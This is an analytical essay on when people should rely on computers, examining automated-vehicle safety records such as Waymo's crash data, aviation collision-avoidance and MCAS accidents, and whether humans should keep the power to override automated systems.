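The clerk who accepts 80% of the labels does worst, although her acceptance rate matches the program's accuracy. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, reversing a label helps only when the label is more likely to be wrong than right. A clerk who can't tell good labels from bad ones should accept all of them, unless she could do better by ignoring the program.

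That depends on how well she would judge the claims alone. If she would get 90 out of 100 right without help, accepting 95 labels at random wastes her skill and leaves her with 77 right. If she would get only 60 right, the same habit improves her decisions considerably, and a colleague of equal ability who refuses to use the program is making the error of disuse. Nobody can identify misuse or disuse from an acceptance rate without measuring how well people do on their own.

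The clerk can also do better by learning where the program is weak. Suppose the program correctly labels 57 of 60 car accident claims but only 23 of 40 flood claims, so its total is still 80. If the clerk can judge 30 of the flood claims correctly herself, she should accept the program's labels for car claims and ignore them for flood claims, which gives her 87 correct decisions. She doesn't need to spot any individual wrong labels, but someone must have tested the program separately on each type of claim.

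In the emergency department study by Brodeur and colleagues, the language model's diagnoses at triage were more accurate than the physicians'. A physician who always adopted the model's diagnosis would have done better on those cases than by working alone, but would still have been wrong in about a third of them. Whether physicians using the model would do better than the model alone depends on which of its diagnoses they rejected, and we can't learn that by testing the model and the physicians separately.

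The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone who really is trustworthy. The same distinction applies to how far people should rely on a computer. A hospital that tests a program carefully but misses a rare bug has relied on it with good reason, even though the program lets an error through. A hospital that buys an excellent program because it liked the brochure has been lucky. Judging the hospitals only by their results would therefore be misleading about whether each had good reason to rely on its program.

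### Errors in both directions

Psychologists have named three tendencies that can lead to misuse and disuse. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a computer's output over other evidence, even evidence the person can plainly see. Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use a program that performs better than the alternative, for example after seeing it make a mistake. Algorithm appreciation is giving advice more weight because it comes from a program rather than a person. Experiments have found each of these in some settings, so a general claim that people trust computers too much or too little is hard to defend.

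To find out whether people in a particular setting trust a computer too much or too little, researchers can ask them to decide alone, show them the computer's advice and then let them revise their answers. Some of the advice must be wrong, and the researchers must know which. People who switch from a right answer to the computer's wrong one are relying on it too much in those cases, and people who keep a wrong answer after seeing the right one are relying on it too little. Researchers need to count both errors, because if all the advice in an experiment were wrong, someone who always ignored computers would appear to be relying on them correctly.

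The blinded trial of MYCIN hid the source of every prescription. This made it a better test of the program's competence, but it also removed any effect of knowing that a computer was involved. To measure that effect, which the trial was not designed to do, researchers would have to show two groups identical advice and tell only one of them that it came from a computer.

Refusing to use a computer counts as disuse only if using it would have been worthwhile overall, and we can't tell that from its record of correct answers alone. MYCIN never entered routine use, but a physician who declined to spend half an hour on a consultation may have sensibly decided it wasn't worth the time, without doubting the advice.

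Misuse can also be hard to see from outside. A driver who stops watching the road while a driver-assistance system steers is relying on it further than its design allows, even if the trip ends safely. Fifty safe trips don't justify the habit, though the driver may feel they do. They are evidence only about the roads and weather on those trips, and the driver wasn't watching closely enough to notice near misses.

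### What surveys can show

Surveys record what people say about computers rather than how much they rely on them. Ryan cites a 2018 Pew Research Center survey of 979 technology experts, business leaders and activists, in which 63% believed AI would leave people better off and 37% did not. He also cites a survey by the investment firm Blumberg Capital in which half of 1,000 US citizens said they were fearful about AI.

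Both surveys are old and predate the language models that many people would have in mind if asked the same questions today. Their questions also differed. Since a person can be afraid of AI and still expect it to do more good than harm, the results don't show that experts are more trusting than the public.

Even a current survey with better questions would be weak evidence about whether people should rely on computers. Most people asked whether they would ride in a self-driving car don't know its crash record in detail, so their answers can't add much to the evidence from that record. Their answers may also have little to do with safety or accuracy. Someone might want a person to decide their loan application so that they can explain their circumstances, even if they believe a computer would make fewer mistakes.

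Ryan argues that low confidence in AI need not last, because people once lacked confidence in telephones and trains and now use them everywhere. The comparison shows that confidence can grow, but familiarity could increase confidence in a product even if it became no safer. O'Neill points out more generally that people can trust deceivers and withhold trust from those who deserve it.

Surveys are more useful for predicting whether people will use a system. A city planning a driverless bus service needs to know how many residents would refuse to board, whatever the safety record. If the record is good and many would refuse, their refusal may be disuse, but the city has to establish the safety record separately from the survey.

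### Why users stop asking questions

Moor worried about misuse, warning that even a computer's own users may accept its output too uncritically. He didn't explain why they would be so easily misled, given that they are in the best position to notice mistakes. Buechner's account of trust between people suggests a reason. He argues that saving effort is an essential part of trust, because nobody could list everything that might go wrong when they depend on someone else, let alone watch for all of it. Much the same is true of computers, since some unquestioning reliance is part of what makes them worth using. A clerk who investigated every insurance claim as thoroughly as she did before she had the program would save no time by using it.

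Experience can make this reliance stronger than it should be. Suppose a user carefully checks the first 20 answers from a new program. If the program is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, there is about a 1% chance that the user will find no mistakes (0.8<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.012). If the program is right 99.5% of the time, the chance is about 90% (0.995<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.905). The user of the better program will probably conclude that checking is a waste of time, and for most purposes that is correct. But over 10,000 decisions the program will still make about 50 mistakes, and the user may have stopped looking for them.

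Buechner also notes that people who stop paying attention tend to assume they would know if something were out of the ordinary, so when they notice nothing, they conclude that all is well. This reasoning is only as good as their ability to notice problems. A driver will usually realise that something is wrong when a navigation program directs the car into a lake, but a physician may not when a program names the wrong one of two diseases with similar symptoms. An explanation from the program might help the physician notice the error, but it could also make the wrong answer more persuasive.

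This adds to Moor's warning, because telling users to be more critical is unlikely to be enough. They can't question everything and may not recognise the answers that most need questioning, so they need to know in advance when to be suspicious. They can learn this from the answer to Moor's question about the nature of a computer's competence, if that answer reaches the person using the computer as well as the person who bought it.

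Nguyen quotes a trail-running manual that gives advice of this kind. It tells runners not to trust wooden bridges and stiles, or the churned-up ground on either side of them, and to slow down for a few strides before speeding up again. Runners then don't have to test every step of the route. Similarly, a hospital could tell its staff that a program for reading chest scans has been accurate on adults but nobody has tested it on children. The staff could then accept most of its results quickly and examine the children's scans themselves.

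## Have automated vehicles shown that they drive better than people?

Driving is a good test of Moor's idea that a computer's record can justify relying on it. Millions of people drive every day, police reports usually capture their worst mistakes, and driverless cars have now covered hundreds of millions of miles on public roads. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has the strongest record. That record is good evidence that Waymo's cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same city streets, but it is weaker evidence about deaths and no evidence about other companies' cars.

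### How many miles are enough?

Human drivers in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013 while driving nearly 3 trillion miles. That is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so an automated car could drive for a very long time without killing anyone and still be more dangerous than a human driver.

In 2016, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far automated cars would have to go to rule this out. Suppose the cars are exactly as deadly as human drivers, with a rate F of 1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup> deaths per mile. The chance that they drive n miles without a death is (1 − F)<sup>n</sup>, which is very close to e<sup>−nF</sup>. Once that chance has fallen to 5%, a clean record would be surprising enough to reject the supposition with 95% confidence:

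e<sup>−nF</sup> = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) / F = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover this distance.

A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, where the chance of at most one death in n miles, e<sup>−nF</sup>(1 + nF), falls to 5%. Two deaths raise it to about 578 million. One death in 435 million miles would be less than a quarter of the human rate, but the extra miles are needed to rule out luck.

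Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so researchers can settle questions about injuries much sooner. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results for three questions. The last row assumes that the cars really are 20% better than people and requires an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| What the miles must establish, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
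| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving them before release. Waymo's cars have since driven much further than a 100-car test fleet could, and Waymo (2026) reported more than 4 million miles a week in March. But those cars were carrying paying passengers through ordinary traffic, so the public was exposed to the risk while the company was still measuring it. This is a problem for Moor's approach whenever a computer's failures are rare and serious, because people can't wait for a long record before relying on the computer if they have to rely on it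 to get that record.

### Waymo's driverless record

In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published the company's most detailed peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They sorted the crashes from 56.7 million miles without a human driver into 11 types, then compared the number of each type with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and injury crashes involving only one vehicle also fell significantly. An earlier comparison, over 7.1 million miles, found that the rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% lower than for human drivers.

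Waymo updates these figures using the same methods. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The counts in the first three rows of the table follow from the percentages and differences it published.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
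| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Luck is unlikely to explain why there were only three crashes. A standard 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 crashes would be 85% fewer than the 58 estimated for human drivers. This calculation takes the 58 as given, so it doesn't account for errors in that estimate.

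The results for individual cities call for more caution. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in the Atlanta area, where its vehicles had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two over that distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none.

The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, but in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. That is 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes per mile. But these crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and only about a sixth of the human total, so the shares alone could make the cars look unusually prone to them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* has this limitation because it compares the mix of crashes across every company that reports to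 the federal government. This method needs no mileage figures, but it can't show whether any company's cars crash more or less often than people do.

All these counts include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault, which matters especially for deaths. Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. At least two fatal crashes in 2025 involved its driverless cars. In San Francisco, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and was then struck by another car.

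Neither crash is evidence that Waymo's car drove badly, but with two deaths, Kalra and Paddock's figure for a record without deaths doesn't apply. The requirement becomes 578 million miles, more than twice what Waymo had driven by June. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while the same death counts against Waymo if any one of them was its car. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed after 100. The national rate also covers freeways, trucks and motorcycles. The large reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, but nobody has demonstrated one directly.

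### Which human drivers?

Waymo's researchers also estimate the crash rate for human drivers. They start with police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Dense neighbourhoods have more crashes, so the researchers give each area the same weight in the human figures as it has in Waymo's mileage. Finally, they raise the figure for injury crashes to account for the 32% that, according to a federal estimate, people don't report to the police.

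The last adjustment increases the human injury rate by nearly half, from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Without it, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower than the human rate, rather than 82% lower. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

Differences in the human crash rates also explain much of the variation between cities. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Its own rates in the two cities are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49. If the human rate in San Francisco were also 2.49, Waymo's reduction there would be 73%.

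A more basic question is whether average drivers are the right comparison. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal crashes and distraction in 10%. Waymo defends the average because it wants to know how its cars change existing road safety, which is a reasonable question for a city to ask. But a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver wants to know how the robotaxi compares with sober drivers.

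Waymo says that it can't produce a reliable crash rate for sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. As a rough check, suppose that excluding impaired and distracted drivers would halve the expected number of serious crashes, from 58 to 29. Waymo's three serious crashes would still be about 90% fewer. A very careful driver in a new car might do better than that, but Waymo's advantage isn't due only to impaired and distracted human drivers.

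The driving conditions are a more serious limitation. Waymo's cities have little or no snow, and its estimate for human drivers excludes freeways. In a 2026 recall notice, NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, warned that Waymo's software might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a fix. Nobody could have predicted this fault from the crash record on city streets, just as MYCIN's results on older antibiotics couldn't show how well it would choose among new ones.

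### A record is only as good as its reporting

Waymo has an interest in the result, and peer reviewers don't normally check a company's crash counts. Outsiders can do some of this checking because a federal order requires companies that operate automated driving systems to report their crashes, including minor ones, and Waymo publishes the identification numbers of the reports it used. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) mentions analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI that support the company's safety claim. But anyone who starts from the same reports will miss whatever those reports omit.

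Insurance claims provide evidence that doesn't depend on police reports. The insurer Swiss Re compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers from the same areas and also found substantial reductions. These were liability claims, which seek payment for harm the insured driver allegedly caused, so they come closer to measuring fault than crash counts do. Swiss Re did the work with Waymo, so the study adds a second method but isn't an independent check.

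Cruise, a rival company owned by General Motors, misreported a serious crash. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's early accounts to regulators left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month, and in 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report with the federal government.

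A crash count wouldn't have exposed this omission, because the collision was one injury crash with or without the dragging, and a human driver had started it. But the dragging showed that the car could move off with a person trapped underneath, which a regulator needed to know to judge the car's competence. People need an honest description of what happened in each crash as well as a count.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Cruise and Waymo with human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco and found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. The samples were small, with about one million driverless miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise, so they provide some evidence about minor crashes but almost none about deaths. Even so, the difference is a reason to distrust general statements about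 the safety of automated vehicles, because one company's good record is not much evidence about another company's system.

There is much less evidence about Tesla's robotaxis than about Waymo's. Tesla began its service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee supervising from the passenger seat. Supervised miles can't be added to a driverless record, because the employee may have prevented crashes. The same is true of the many more miles that Tesla owners have driven with driver assistance. Tesla also asked the regulator to keep the descriptions in its early crash reports confidential, so outsiders couldn't judge how its cars had behaved.

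### School buses

Crash rates leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing the road. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses. The school district in Austin had documented 19 cases by early December, according to NPR, including one in which a car passed while a student was still in the road.

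Waymo explained the fault in a filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software included a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. This feature had caused no trouble until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off to clear the way. All 3,067 cars in the driverless fleet had the defect. Waymo updated them between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall in December, reporting 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

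The violations continued, and the Austin district's count had reached 24 by January 2026 (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (Reuters, 2026, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

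One of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on. This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

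These five drivers show that people break this law too. Without knowing how often human drivers pass a stopped bus when they meet one, we can't say whether Waymo's cars were worse. But one faulty software release made thousands of cars dangerous in the same way within a few weeks, whereas a careless driver endangers the children on one street. If the company has found the right cause, it can also correct all the cars at once, which nobody can do with human drivers.

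The episode also makes a long record harder to rely on. Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software, and the school bus fault began with a single release. A passenger relies on the latest version, which may have hardly any record of its own. The earlier miles are still relevant, because most of the system carries over and the same company tests each release. But Waymo needs other evidence that a new version is safe before putting it on the road.

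The company says it provides a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to release, supported by test results and an explanation of how the system works. Moor treated such analysis as optional, but it looks necessary for software that changes every few weeks.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road between stopped vehicles near an elementary school in Santa Monica. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb. The car had been travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car braked to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo estimated with a computer model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about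 14 mph, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026).

If the model is right, the car reacted much better than a person would have. A car moving at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of the same car at 6 mph. But the estimate concerns what a driver does after the child appears, and good drivers also slow down beforehand. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car had driven cautiously enough, given that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.

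A rough calculation from rounded speeds suggests that the car would have stopped just before reaching her if it had been going 15 mph instead of 17 and had braked equally hard from the same point. Braking distance is proportional to the square of speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes as much distance as stopping completely from almost 16 mph (17<sup>2</sup> − 6<sup>2</sup> = 253, and √253 ≈ 15.9). The limit was 15 mph until about 40 feet before the place where the car hit her. The car could therefore have braked better than an attentive person would have and still have approached the school too fast.

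In Moor's terms, the standard for whether a car hit someone is clear, but the standard for whether it was cautious enough is fuzzy. Experienced drivers might disagree about the right speed past a row of stopped cars outside a school. Poor judgement of this kind will eventually affect the crash rate, but only after children have run into the road often enough for it to cause crashes.

Crash rates also leave out the harm a stopped car can do. When a power cut in December 2025 turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, many Waymo cars stopped in the road, including at junctions, and the company suspended its service. Stopping may have been safest for each car individually, but dozens of stopped cars can block a street that an ambulance needs. A human driver would usually have crept through or pulled over.

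### How much better is good enough?

The case for releasing automated vehicles early starts from the number of people human drivers kill. Kalra and Paddock point out that it would also be a serious error to conclude wrongly that the cars are no better than people, because this could delay a technology that saves lives. If automated cars did a tenth of American driving and were only 10% less deadly than people, they would prevent about 330 deaths a year, based on 2013 figures. If the government waited five years for better cars, about 1,600 more people would die.

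The argument assumes that the government knows the cars are 10% better. By Kalra and Paddock's method, demonstrating a 10% lower death rate would take about 51 billion miles of driving, nearly 190 times what Waymo had driven by June 2026. A rule that admits cars once they are proven slightly safer than people would therefore admit none in practice. Regulators can either allow cars on weaker evidence or require a larger advantage, which takes fewer miles to demonstrate. Even someone who would be happy with a 10% improvement therefore has a practical reason to require a larger one.

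Other reasons for a higher bar concern who bears the risk. Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but the pedestrians around it haven't agreed to the risk. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that a better average isn't enough, because it could conceal reckless behaviour or a transfer of risk to vulnerable people. A car that protected its passengers very well but hit slightly more cyclists might still cause fewer casualties overall. Waymo's figures address part of this objection, since injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists have each fallen by more than 80%. The figures don't include a separate rate for children, who behave differently from adults near roads and were at risk in both the school bus cases and Santa Monica.

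Being safer than people on average is also a poor excuse for not repairing a fault that a company knows how to fix. If Waymo's cars were safer overall but still drove past stopped school buses, it would make sense to require a repair and keep the cars on the road, since removing them all might leave more passengers with worse drivers. The right response depends on how dangerous the fault is and whether the company can avoid it until it is fixed, as Waymo tried to do when it restricted freeway driving.

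Kalra and Paddock recommend rules that change as evidence comes in, with pilot programmes and scheduled reviews. This approach makes sense because a small fleet can't do much harm, even if it is much more dangerous than anyone believes. A system ten times as deadly as human drivers would be expected to kill about 0.1 people in its first million miles, and would probably cause enough injuries in those miles to reveal the problem. Over 100 million miles, it would be expected to kill about 11. A regulator can therefore let a company start with modest evidence, as long as the company reports what its cars do and expands its fleet no faster than its driving record grows.

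## Should a person always be able to override the computer?

Limiting the size of a fleet reduces the harm a bad automated car can do, but many people would also want someone on board who could take the wheel. Moor considered a more general rule, that computers should never make decisions people can't override. He thought it the most reasonable of his three simple rules, especially given all the stories in which computers take control and enslave people, but he rejected it too.

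In Moor's counterexample, tens of thousands of people die in car accidents each year while people do the driving. Deaths, injuries and damage fall substantially once computers take over, but the accident rate soars when people override the computer. Moor thought there would then be a persuasive moral and prudential argument for making overrides impossible, at least in practice.

### When overriding helps

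A computer's good average record isn't enough to support this conclusion. A computer can drive better than people and still make mistakes that someone in the car could have caught. The conclusion also depends on when people intervene and what happens when they do.

Suppose that computer-driven cars meet 100,000 emergencies a year and would crash in 1,000 of them if no one overrode the computer. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that an override always changes the outcome, either preventing a crash that would have happened or causing one that the computer would have avoided.

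| How people override | Crashes prevented | Crashes caused | Total crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 times, at random | 20 | 1,980 | 2,960 |
| 2,000 times, including 800 when the computer is wrong | 800 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| 1,000 times, including 800 when the computer is wrong | 800 | 200 | 400 |

In the third row, people catch 80% of the computer's mistakes and interfere in only about 1.2% of the emergencies it would have handled well. Crashes still rise by 40% because the computer handles far more emergencies well than badly. As with the insurance clerk's reversals, overrides help under these assumptions only if people intervene mostly when the computer is wrong.

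In practice, a needless override often does no harm. Let p be the share of overrides that happen when the computer is wrong, s the chance that such an override prevents the crash, and c the chance that a needless override causes one. Overrides reduce the number of crashes when

ps > (1 − p)c

In the table, s and c are both 1, so p has to be more than a half. If only one needless override in ten causes a crash, p has to be more than 1/11, or about 9%. The people in the third row, for whom p is 40%, would then reduce crashes from 1,000 to 320.

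Moor supposes that accidents soar when people override the computer, but his conclusion follows only if overriding causes the extra accidents. People grab the wheel when something looks dangerous, so trips with an override would probably include more accidents than other trips even if every override helped. If 30 out of 100 overrides end in a crash, for example, the computer alone might have crashed in 50 of the same situations. To show that overriding causes accidents, someone has to estimate what the computer would have done if nobody had touched the controls.

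The conclusion also holds only if no limited form of override would work better than a complete ban. A car could let passengers tell it to pull over without letting them steer, or accept overrides only from trained operators. The accident figures must include rare failures that affect many cars at once, such as a bad software update, because overrides might be most useful when every car has the same fault.

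### Two air disasters

Airline crews have had to decide within seconds whether to follow a computer, an air traffic controller or their own judgement, and official investigators have reconstructed some of these decisions in detail.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance computer. When two aircraft with TCAS get dangerously close, their units coordinate so that one advises its crew to climb and the other advises its crew to descend.

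The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) describes a mid-air collision between a Tupolev and a Boeing. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict too late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, then advised them to climb and advised the Boeing's crew to descend. According to the BFU's transcript, one person in the Tupolev's cockpit said, "It says 'climb'", and another said, "He is guiding us down". The Tupolev's crew kept descending, while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended too. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the Boeing's crew received the advice to descend, killing all 71 people on board.

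The controller was worse informed than the computers he contradicted. The Tupolev's crew didn't tell him what TCAS had advised, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, and the Boeing's crew reported their descent only 13 seconds before the collision. But the Tupolev's crew had some excuse for obeying him. The BFU found that the rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. It also found that the air traffic control company had for years tolerated leaving one controller on duty at quiet times of night while the other rested.

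The BFU concluded that crews must follow a TCAS advisory without delay, because the system makes sense only if all crews rely on it. When two computers coordinate their advice, a crew that overrides one of them also undermines the other crew's attempt to escape. Even a pilot with good judgement might make everyone less safe by overriding the advice, so the reason for following it doesn't depend only on TCAS being more accurate than a controller.

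Überlingen therefore supports Moor's claim that overriding can be worse than obeying, but the investigators didn't propose taking the controls away from pilots. Crews still fly the manoeuvre themselves, and Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, makes an exception to the duty to comply for fundamental dangers such as hitting the ground. Given this freedom, some crews will still choose badly. In 2011, according to SKYbrary's *A319 / PRM1, en-route, near Fribourg Switzerland, 2011*, an experienced crew abandoned a TCAS climb to follow a controller's instruction to descend. They passed another aircraft with a separation of 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

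The Boeing 737 MAX crashes had almost the opposite cause. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was dangerously high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor in use gave a false reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people.

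The crew of flight 610 could have overridden MCAS by cutting the electric power to the part of the tail that it moved. Pilots flying the same aircraft the previous day had met the same fault, done this and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the crew of flight 610 had to diagnose the problem amid several other misleading warnings. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the crew did cut the power, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the hand wheel that moves the tail. MCAS activated again after the power came back on, and all 157 people on board died.

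These crews had evidence that MCAS did not use, including readings from the second sensor and their other instruments. Before the aircraft returned to service, regulators required the software to compare both sensors and limited its force so that pilots could always counter it by pulling back on the control column. This supports keeping an override, but it also shows that a switch in the cockpit isn't enough, because pilots have to know what they are overriding, recognise the fault in time and be physically able to correct it.

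### Supervising a car that drives itself

A person supervising a level 2 driver-assistance system can override it at any moment by braking or turning the wheel. Investigations of Tesla's Autopilot suggest that this ability does little good when drivers aren't paying attention.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed a long investigation of Autopilot in 2024 after analysing 956 crashes, according to Quartz. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reports that in 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. It also found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how much of the driving it did. Tesla had recalled more than two million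 cars in December 2023 to improve the warnings. NHTSA opened a new inquiry into that remedy, partly because some cars crashed after receiving it.

We can't tell from these figures whether drivers made Autopilot more or less safe overall, because a collection of crashes leaves out the ones drivers prevented. The findings also don't support removing the driver's controls, since Tesla designed the system to need a supervisor. They do show that a company can't assume drivers will supervise well just because the manual requires it.

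The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a task because people do it imperfectly, then ask a person to watch for the computer's failures. But even a highly motivated person can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The person also gets out of practice, and then has to take over in the situations the computer couldn't handle.

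Taking over also takes time. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The participants took between about two and 26 seconds, and were generally slower and less predictable if they had been reading. People respond faster in emergencies, but at 70 mph a car travels about 300 feet in three seconds. Even after taking the wheel, a driver may not understand what is happening on the road.

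### What Waymo's test drivers prevented

Waymo's early testing provides the comparison Moor's argument requires, because the company estimated what its cars would have done if nobody had intervened. In 2019, its cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with trained operators behind the wheel. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations of what would have happened each time an operator took over if the software had kept driving. The researchers gave the software the car's position, speed and sensor readings from just before the takeover, then simulated the next few seconds. If the simulated car crossed another road user's path, they used a model of human reactions to predict whether that person would have braked or swerved in time.

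The cars had 20 actual contacts with other vehicles, people or objects, including one during 65,000 miles without an operator. Simulations indicated that operators had prevented another 27 and made two of the actual ones less severe. Operators therefore prevented 57% of the 47 actual and simulated contacts, and prevented or lessened the severity of 62%. Most of the 47 were minor, and nearly all involved a mistake by another road user, but eight were serious enough to set off an airbag, five of them only in simulation.

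The 27 contacts that Waymo's operators prevented are a strong reason not to remove the override too early. Anyone who looked only at what happened on the road would have counted just the other 20. If Waymo had removed the operators that year because the cars' record looked good, it would have had more than twice as many contacts over the same distance.

Schwall and colleagues also found that more than 99.9% of takeovers, most of which weren't for safety reasons, would have led to no contact if the operator had done nothing. This puts p in the earlier formula below 0.1%, so the overrides could still reduce crashes, but only if needless ones almost never caused any. A startled passenger may not meet that condition, even if trained test drivers do.

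The simulations depend on Waymo's own models, and other road users might have reacted differently. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that neither simulation nor real driving would be enough by itself to decide whether a system is ready. Professional operators can fail too. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its operator was looking away from the road.

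Waymo has since removed the operators, and its driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets. Moor could be right about these cars now, even though he would have been wrong about the cars of 2019. People still help the cars remotely, which has its own risks. In one case, a remote assistant wrongly told a stopped car that a school bus wasn't loading children.

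### Does adding a person improve decisions in general?

Many experiments outside transport have measured how well people and computers perform separately and together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) combined 370 results from 106 of these experiments. In more than 95% of the systems, the computer gave advice and a person made the final decision, so the experiments are a reasonable test of the power to override.

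The researchers expressed every result as a standardised difference, g, the gap between two averages divided by how much individual results vary. People with a computer did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but the combination did worse than either the person or the computer alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). A hospital that compared physicians with and without a program might therefore conclude that the combination was a success, and not notice that the program alone would have done better.

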